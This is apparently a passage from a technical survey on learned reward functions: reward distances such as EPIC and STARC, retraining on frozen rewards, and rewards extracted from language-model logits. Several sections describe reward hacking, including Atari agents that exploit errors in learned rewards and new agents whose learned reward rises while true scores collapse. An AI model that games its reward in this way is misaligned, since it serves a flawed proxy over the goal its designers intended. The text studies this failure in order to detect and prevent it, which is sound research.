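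Tucker and colleagues also tested their method's second classifier, the one that tells the expert's play from the agent's. They showed it new play by the same expert. If it mistook more than half of this for the agent's play, it had memorised the training examples. Compressing the images reduced this overfitting in Enduro even more than using about 16 times as many frames did, but the larger data set improved the agent's play more. A reward model can therefore do better on new data without producing a better policy. (The only earlier attempt at video games that they knew of was by Eiji Uchibe, who used logistic regression to separate expert from other transitions and trained a deep network on the resulting reward. It rarely beat plain cloning.)

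In the same year, Ibarz and colleagues covered the score display with a black background and trained agents for 50 million steps on rewards learned from demonstrations and comparisons between clips. In most experiments a program made the comparisons from the hidden score, which removed human error. Some of their average scores were:

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true reward |
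|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The last column helps distinguish a bad reward from poor training. In Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, even an agent trained on the true reward fell far short of the demonstrator, so most of the gap is not evidence against the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues note that the comparison is unequal, because labels covered less than 1 per cent of the experience of the agent trained on the learned reward, while the agent trained on the true reward saw the score at every step.

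End states caused trouble in Seaquest, for example. Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty. The submarine has to surface for air, but the agent gained more reward by staying down and shooting than it lost to the penalty.

They also compared the rewards directly, plotting the learned reward against the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two matched perfectly up to scale and a constant, every point would fall on a straight line. The points for Enduro came close to this, especially over the longer stretches. In Q*bert, the reward learned from human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human labellers penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout,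 the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

### Reward distances: EPIC, DARD and STARC

A plot of the learned reward against the true one can make a harmless difference look serious, because shaping changes the individual rewards but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between reward functions, EPIC, that ignores both shaping and scale and needs no policy training. The calculation has three steps:

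1. Choose a distribution of states and a distribution of actions, and draw states S and S' and an action A from them independently.
2. Replace each reward R(s,a,s') by R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ].
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The second step removes shaping. An offset of 5 in state s adds 5 to both R(s,a,s') and the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the offset cancels. The offset of the next state cancels in the same way. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 even if their scales differ. The distance is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

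Gleave and colleagues prove that if we train an optimal policy on one reward and judge it by another reward R, the loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward R, and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies make. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, provided the coverage is good. But it is loose. With K = 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 16, although rewards between −1 and 1 can never cause a loss above 20.

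Because EPIC draws states independently, it also evaluates rewards on impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward's training data contains nothing like this, so its output there is arbitrary. The paper's distance, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment, which keeps the inputs much closer to the training data. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD was significantly better than EPIC at predicting the performance of trained policies.

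Impossible moves can make EPIC treat two fitted rewards as different even when they rank all policies identically in the real environment. For example, adding 5 to the scores at A changes the fitted reward for going there from −0.7 to 4.3, whatever the next state. Real shaping would instead give −0.7 + 5 − 4.5 = −0.2 on an imagined move from A back to A. The sampled reward r̂ avoids this problem because it includes the next state explicitly.

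Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve the problem by averaging over the real next states. One version of their method chooses any fixed policy π and replaces each reward by

E[ R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γ V^π(S') ],

which is how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow π from the start. It then divides the adjusted rewards by their overall size and measures the distance between the results. If π is the classifier's greedy policy and the reward is the exact extracted one, the adjusted rewards are just the negatives of the score gaps.

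Take the true reward for the road crossing to be 1 for reaching the far side. With "always go" as π, its adjusted values are −0.09 for waiting at A, −0.1 for waiting at B, and 0 for going. The extracted reward gives −1 and −1.5 for the waits. After dividing each set by the square root of its sum of squares, the straight-line distance between them is 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 2. Here are the results for four rewards, all of which would pass the return comparison:

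| Reward | Expert's shortfall | STARC distance from true reward | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the original scores | 0 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| The same, with 5 added to the scores at A | 0 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Extracted from the backwards scores | 2.35 | 1.98 | 0 |

The distance in the first row is nonzero because the two rewards rank some bad policies differently. Under the extracted reward, stopping in the middle of the road forever is worse than never leaving the kerb, but both earn 0 under the true reward.

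Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The distance also limits the loss from any switch to a policy that the learned reward prefers, measured as a fraction of the range of possible true returns. A large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a large loss. EPIC lacks this second guarantee, and Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on the loss for DARD. The constants in the STARC guarantees depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.14 doesn't translate directly into a loss.

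To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random decision problems with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring sizes by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

Estimates from samples are less reliable. On Reacher, a simulated arm with continuous states, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it (the correct value is 0), 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward (the correct value is 2). The order is right, but noise compresses the range, so an estimate is hard to interpret without others for comparison. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when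 the data contain few of the possible transitions.

All these distances compare two reward functions, and an apprentice has only one. In a benchmark, researchers can supply the true reward as the second. Gleave and colleagues also suggest using a careful estimate in its place, because an estimate within ε of the true reward changes each measured distance by at most ε. When neither is available, they propose comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting the largest cluster. This seems risky for extracted rewards, since classifiers trained on the same recordings with the same margin may agree for reasons unrelated to the expert. Disagreement is more informative, because if two classifiers predict the same actions but their rewards are far apart, the recordings have not determined the reward.

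### Low error on typical data

A test that takes less compute is to hold back some transitions and measure the regressor's error on them. Skalse and colleagues object that this checks the reward on only one distribution of data, and that optimising the reward leads the agent to a different one.

A regressor can have a small average error on held-out transitions and still lead to a bad policy. The one in the earlier example made only one mistake, which was to overrate waiting at the kerb by 1.05. If such waits make up 1 per cent of the held-out transitions, its average error is 0.0105. But the policy trained on its reward waits forever, which returns −8 instead of 2 under the exact extracted reward.

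More generally, if the average absolute error is ε and every state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, no single error can exceed ε/p. Under the exact reward, the best policy for the fitted reward then has a return at most 2ε / (p(1 − γ)) lower than the optimal policy's. A low enough average error therefore guarantees a good policy, but the rarer the rarest state-action pair is, the lower that error must be. For example, when p is 0.01, the average error must be below 0.0005 to guarantee that every error stays below 0.05, the limit found earlier for the road crossing.

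One remedy is to stop training before the agent exploits such errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance at first and then worsens it. It proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, and bounds the loss. Another remedy is to collect new data from the states the agent visits. For an apprentice, new transitions can correct the regressor, but correcting the classifier requires an expert willing to demonstrate from those states.

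### Retraining on a frozen reward

Many methods train the reward and the policy together, so good play doesn't show that the reward could train another policy. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward from their best run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, and did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, they collected more learned reward while their game scores collapsed, because they had found behaviour with a learned reward that was too high. When the reward was still being trained alongside the agent, labellers could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

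McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the same failure more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They learned rewards from 2,000 simulated comparisons in HalfCheetah, a running robot, and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training, up to 8 million steps, improved the first agent but made the new agents worse.

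According to McKinney and colleagues, this is probably because a better first agent produces mostly good runs, so the reward is learned from few bad ones. A new agent performs badly at first, so the reward guides it poorly. This weakness is even greater with an expert's recordings.

In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms. The first agents rarely visited the other room, and a single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Those predictions attracted some of the new agents, which earned almost no true return. Averaging five networks reduced these false peaks, and every new agent did at least as well as the first agents. The first agents did equally well with one network or five, so testing only them would not have revealed the difference. In a simpler grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew with longer training,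 but the new agents did not get worse, so the two tests can give different results.

More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a learned correction to an imperfect reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, and longer training helped in the pandemic task. But the paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible advice, but it also means the reward may fail under much stronger optimisation.

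The classifier method already trains every policy from scratch on a frozen reward, so there is no first agent whose success could be misleading. Retraining with different random seeds, longer runs or another learning algorithm is still useful. If one run collects far more of the extracted reward than the others, its behaviour is worth inspecting closely, even when the true reward is unknown.

### Choosing a test

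| Test | What it needs | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return comparison | The classifier and logs of the trained policy | Errors in extraction, regression or training | Scores unrelated to the expert's goals |
| Expert's shortfall | Expert recordings and an estimate of the best return | A reward that favours other behaviour over the expert's | A zero reward, or a bad policy that ties with the expert's |
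| Error on held-out transitions | New transitions and the classifier | A poor fit on typical transitions | Large errors on rare actions |
| Reward distance | A reference reward and, for DARD and STARC, a simulator or model | Different rankings of policies, before any training | Rewards that are hard to optimise, or a wrong reference |
| True return of the trained policy | The true reward or a game score | Bad behaviour in the test environment | Failures elsewhere, and whether the reward or the training is to blame |
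| Retraining on a frozen reward | Several more training runs, ideally with the true reward | Errors that a new or stronger agent exploits | Errors that none of the runs reach |

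## Rewards extracted from language models

A language model is a classifier like the earlier ones, but it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of a few actions. For any text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss on a huge collection of text, and supervised fine-tuning minimises it on expert answers to prompts.

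*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. Transitions are deterministic, so no regressor has to average over next states. A special token ends the text, after which the value is 0. The discount is usually 1.

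The earlier proof that scores are optimal for their own reward needed a discount below 1. A text of limited length has a last token, so we can work backwards from the end instead. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting, so every language model is the optimal soft Q-function of some reward. They also note that the logits have "a free parameter due to the softmax". This is the same state offset as before, and next-token training does not determine it.

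### What the rewards of a response add up to

Suppose a model describes road crossings using only the words "go" and "wait", and the text ends after the second "go". Its logits are the pedestrian's scores: 2 and 1 before the first "go", and 3 and 1.5 after it. With γ = 1, the soft extracted rewards add up as follows:

| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
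| go go | 0.60 | −0.51 | 1.80 |
| wait go go | 0.16 | −1.83 | 0.49 |
| go wait go | 0.11 | −2.22 | 0.10 |

The last two columns always differ by 2.31, the soft value of the prompt. The values of all later states cancel, as they did in the return comparison, so a response's total reward is its log-probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt.

Offsets therefore can't affect the ranking of complete responses to one prompt. If we add 30 to both logits after an opening "go", the two rewards in "go go" change from −1.20 and 3 to −31.20 and 33, but the total is still 1.80. The offsets do affect the rewards of individual tokens, which an engineer would need to find the step where a solution goes wrong. They also affect comparisons between answers to different prompts, because each total includes its own prompt's offset.

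Ranking responses by this reward is the same as ranking them by probability, which can differ a lot from ranking them by quality. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 60 per cent of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, always in the same words. Each correct wording has a log-probability of −5.1 and the wrong answer has −1.6, so the wrong answer gets a higher reward than every correct one.

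An answer's total log-probability also depends on its length. No token has a positive log-probability, so each additional token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. At an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, a 10-token answer totals −1 and a 100-token answer totals −10.

Treating the total as a measure of quality assumes that the writers of the training text were soft-optimal, meaning that they chose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its true reward. This may be approximately true of expert solutions to mathematics problems. But in text written by millions of people with different aims, a common mistake would count as valuable because it is common.

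### A reward with no further training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward. They call it the endogenous reward and compute it directly from the logits. To prove this, they start from the same kind of inverse problem as IQ-Learn, replace the reward with scores, and use the cancellation along the expert's texts to rewrite the value of the prompt. This leaves the log-likelihood of the expert's tokens, so logits that minimise the training loss also solve the inverse problem.

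But the same logits with any offsets added do too, because the objective here lacks IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards. Li and colleagues get around this by relying on two facts that hold for complete responses at γ = 1. The prompt's value cancels when one compares two responses, and the other offsets amount to shaping.

Their experiments don't use γ = 1, however. Because early tokens influence later ones, they multiply the reward of each successive token by a further 0.95 or, in one benchmark, by 0.93 with a minimum weight of 0.03. They still extract each reward without a discount, so the values no longer cancel. In the road example with a factor of 0.95, "go go" has a total of 1.65 and "wait go go" has 0.25. Adding 30 to both logits after an opening "go" lowers the first total to 0.15 and reverses the ranking without changing any probability. Real logits may not have offsets that differ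 by this much, but nothing in the training loss prevents it. A factor of 0.95 also puts about 95 per cent of the weight on the first 60 tokens, so the final answer of a long solution hardly counts.

They tested the reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. The extracted reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last row of the table shows the same model when asked directly whether a response is good:

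| Accuracy, per cent | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Direct question | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The extracted reward matches a trained reward model without additional training, which is a good result. The advantage comes from chat, though, and on maths, code and the hard pairs its accuracy is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model was also instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that every pretrained model contains such a reward.

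In a second experiment, the prompt included a description of a field's preferences. With the academic description, the preferred response received the higher reward in 77 per cent of academic pairs but only 53 per cent of entertainment pairs. A user can therefore adjust this reward by rewriting the prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model would usually need retraining.

The theory also bounds the error in preferences predicted from the extracted reward. The bound assumes that the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1, that responses have at most H tokens, and that every log-probability is within ε of the expert's. The predicted probability that someone prefers one response to another is then off by at most Hε/2. For 500-token responses, this is informative only if the log-probabilities differ from the expert's by less than 0.004 for every token in every context, including very rare ones.

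Some evidence suggests that language models represent something like value in their internal activations rather than in their logits. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks called probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using less than 1 per cent of the activations in a layer. Setting the most important 1 per cent to zero in a single layer lowered accuracy on a maths benchmark from 75 to 20 per cent, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random activations had almost no effect. The important activations barely overlapped with those most useful for predicting the next token. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and their probes learned from labels of right and wrong answers, which next-token training doesn't provide.

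### Training a model on its own reward

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reward extracted from a frozen copy of itself. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition, from 19.0 to 20.4. The improvement needs an explanation, because the reward contains no information that the model didn't already have.

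As with the pedestrian, maximising reward plus entropy at the original temperature would leave the policy unchanged. The policy that maximises total reward alone always gives the most probable response. With a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, the best policy falls between these two. It raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and then rescales. With β = 1, the probability of "go go" in the road example rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Li and colleagues used β = 0.01. At γ = 1 and with perfect optimisation, this would mean a power of 101, and almost all the probability would go to one response.

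Concentrating on probable responses can improve a model whose errors are mostly random slips. In an example from the paper, the original model starts writing Python code halfway through an algebra problem and gets the wrong answer, while the trained one solves it. But sampling at a lower temperature can have a similar effect without training. Both models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a useful control would be the original model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token.

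The paper instead attributes the gain to reinforcement learning stopping errors from compounding over a long text. It bounds the original model's shortfall from the expert by H²ε and the trained model's by Hε, up to constants. However, a lower upper bound doesn't prove a smaller shortfall. The original model also has a linear bound if we measure reward plus entropy, which a soft-optimal expert maximises. At temperature 1, a model's shortfall on this measure is the difference between its log-probability and the expert's, averaged over the texts it writes, and this is at most Hε.

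Li and colleagues acknowledge that a second round of training would not improve the model, because it would already be optimal for the reward extracted from it. They also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit its learned patterns, and suggest correcting it periodically with human feedback or rule-based checks.

### Token rewards from fine-tuning

*Beyond Imitation* starts from supervised fine-tuning instead of pretraining. It proves that with γ = 1, a final value of 0 and no penalty on the reward, fine-tuning solves the same problem as IQ-Learn. The log-probability of each token is then a shaped version of the reward, so the method drops the state values and uses the log-probabilities directly.

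To deal with the preference for short answers, it subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

The fine-tuned model then trains on this reward with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes each token more likely in proportion to the total reward that follows it.

The experiments used 100,000 prompts with expert answers for both stages and four pretrained models. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of the fine-tuned model it started from. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts:

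| Model | Full method | State values kept | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

The full method also beat SPIN and GSIL, two other ways of learning from the same demonstrations, on all three sets of prompts. The last column matters most for the theory because it shows the results of training on log-probability alone, which is the reward that the proof supports. That training made every model worse than its starting point on these prompts. Most of the benefit comes from subtracting the checkpoint.

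That subtraction depends on the action, so it isn't shaping and can change which policy is best. Suppose the halfway checkpoint goes from the kerb 80 per cent of the time and the final model 73 per cent. Both models go more often than they wait, but going has a reward of −0.09 and waiting has 0.30. Each further "wait" in a text adds another 0.30, up to the length limit. The reward measures how the model changed in the second half of training, which may be a good guide to what it was learning from the expert but is not the expert's reward.

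The subtraction can also reverse the length bias. In every state, r̂ averages at least zero over the final model's own choices, so additional tokens tend to raise the total. Response lengths are therefore worth checking alongside the win rates.

The paper describes the variant in the middle column as log-probability plus the difference in state values, and doesn't mention the checkpoint. If that description is complete, the variant differs from log-probability alone only by shaping, and the paper proves that the two give the same average update. A gap of 8 to 13 points is therefore hard to explain, unless the variant kept the checkpoint or the program gave the end of the text a non-zero value.

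Two further results in *Beyond Imitation* are meant to show that the reward is reliable. One bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, assuming a strongly convex penalty on rewards. But the proof's conditions make the target reward the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert does. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere. The other result guarantees that the true reward rises by at least the gain in r̂ minus 2H times the maximum error on any token. With H set to the experiments' limit of 1,024 tokens, a maximum error of 0.01 per token subtracts about 20.

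The paper also varied the discount from 0.93 to 1, and win rates were highest at 1 for all four models. This fits the theory and is a reason to doubt the discounts Li and colleagues chose, although the two studies used different rewards and tasks.

### Adding a check on the answers: LC-ERD

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, criticise the plain extracted reward for "mimetic bias", meaning that it favours likely text over sound reasoning. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check on the final answer, and combines their logits into a consensus distribution. It then adds a shaping term to the extracted reward. With D(s) as the divergence between the current policy and the consensus in state s, the result is

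log π(a|s) + β [ D(s) − γ D(s') ],

where π is the original model. The state values cancel exactly, because extraction and shaping use the same discount.

For a fixed policy and consensus, the bracketed terms also cancel when summed over a response, leaving only a number that depends on the prompt if D is 0 at the end, so they can't make a sound solution rank above a likely one. They may still speed up learning, and the potential shifts as the policy changes. A second loss, which pulls the model's logits towards the consensus, can change the final policy more directly.

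On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 46.2 per cent before training, 53.9 with the plain reward of Li and colleagues, and 65.2 with LC-ERD. Without the shaping term, LC-ERD scored 58.4. The comparison with the plain reward is uneven because only LC-ERD uses answer checks. However, STaR, an earlier method that also trains on the model's own correct solutions, reached 52.1, so the checks alone don't explain the gain. The paper also reports a rise in "logic consistency" from 48 to 91, but this score measures agreement with the same kind of consensus that LC-ERD trains towards.

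Chen and colleagues argue that softmax normalisation solves the offset problem by fixing the state values and making the reward unique, but the normalised probabilities are the same for every offset. They also argue that filtering by final answer removes the bias, assuming that a correct answer implies valid reasoning. But in their own example, a solution to an inequality problem reaches the right answer because its two errors cancel out.

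### Implicit rewards from preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also reads a reward from a language model's probabilities, but it trains on human judgements. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. Starting from a reference model π_ref, DPO trains a new model π by minimising

−log σ( β log [π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ),

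where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. The quantity β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward of response y.

If readers prefer cautious crossings, DPO might raise the probability of "wait go go" from 0.16 to 0.40 and lower that of "go go" from 0.60 to 0.40. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.91 and −0.40. The cautious response has the higher reward even though the two are now equally likely. A reward taken from the new model's log-probabilities alone would be the same for both.

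The formula has the same form as the reward in *Beyond Imitation*, and both compare two stages of training. In DPO, the change between the stages comes from people's judgements about which responses are better, whereas the fine-tuning in *Beyond Imitation* only shows the model more examples to imitate.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO's reward also splits into one term per token, each a shaped version of the token's true reward. DPO can therefore represent any reward up to shaping, but the preferences don't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

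They also do little to settle how the reward treats new text. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small change of wording produces a state the reward model has probably never seen, and that scores can vary a lot between versions of the same answer. Separately trained reward models have this problem too. In the RM-Bench results, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 63.8 per cent, while the three other trained models averaged 67.4 to 70.1 per cent. The models also differed in size and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the implicit reward.

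### A separate reward network: rePIRL

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn a reward from expert solutions without reading it from a policy's logits. Their expert was the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. A separate network assigns a reward to every token, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the reward network to raise the average reward per token of the expert's solutions and lower that of the policy's failed attempts. The policy's correct attempts count as expert solutions.
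2. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on a sum of two rewards: whether the answer is correct, and the network's reward with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1.

In theory, the first step requires a sum over every possible text. The method approximates this sum with samples from the current policy, giving more weight to samples with a high reward relative to their probability. Averaging over tokens reduces the incentive to write longer texts to gain more reward.

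The experiments compared the method with plain copying of the expert, with reinforcement learning from answer checks alone, and with PRIME, which learns an implicit reward like DPO's from answer checks. The table gives average accuracy for a 3-billion- and a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
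| Copying the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Answer checks alone | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

Copying the expert's solutions made both models worse at both tasks, so their logits would have been a poor source for a reward. The separate network extracted useful information from the same solutions, and rePIRL had the best average in every column. Some margins are small. In maths, the 3B model scored 1.8 points higher than with answer checks alone, mostly from two additional problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30. PRIME also didn't use the expert's solutions, so comparing it with rePIRL doesn't isolate the effect of using a separate network.

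Wu and colleagues argue that an implicit reward like PRIME's is valid only under strong assumptions, including that the outcome reward is the total reward for the response. If the outcome reward measures only whether the answer is correct, the method divides that reward among the tokens and leaves out other qualities, such as conciseness. They also object that the log-ratio omits a normalising term. This term is constant across complete responses to the same prompt, so omitting it there is harmless, but it affects the rewards of individual tokens. A separate network has a similar problem, because an expert's solution gets the same average reward however the total is divided among its tokens.

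They also froze the reward network and used it to train a fresh copy of the 4B model on the MATH problems, without any answer checks. The new model did about as well as one trained with the checks. Several rewards learned for Atari games failed this frozen-reward test, and passing it is better evidence that a reward is reusable than any agreement between logits and returns. However, the frozen network had already learned from attempts that an answer checker had sorted into right and wrong, and the expert's solutions alone don't contain that information.
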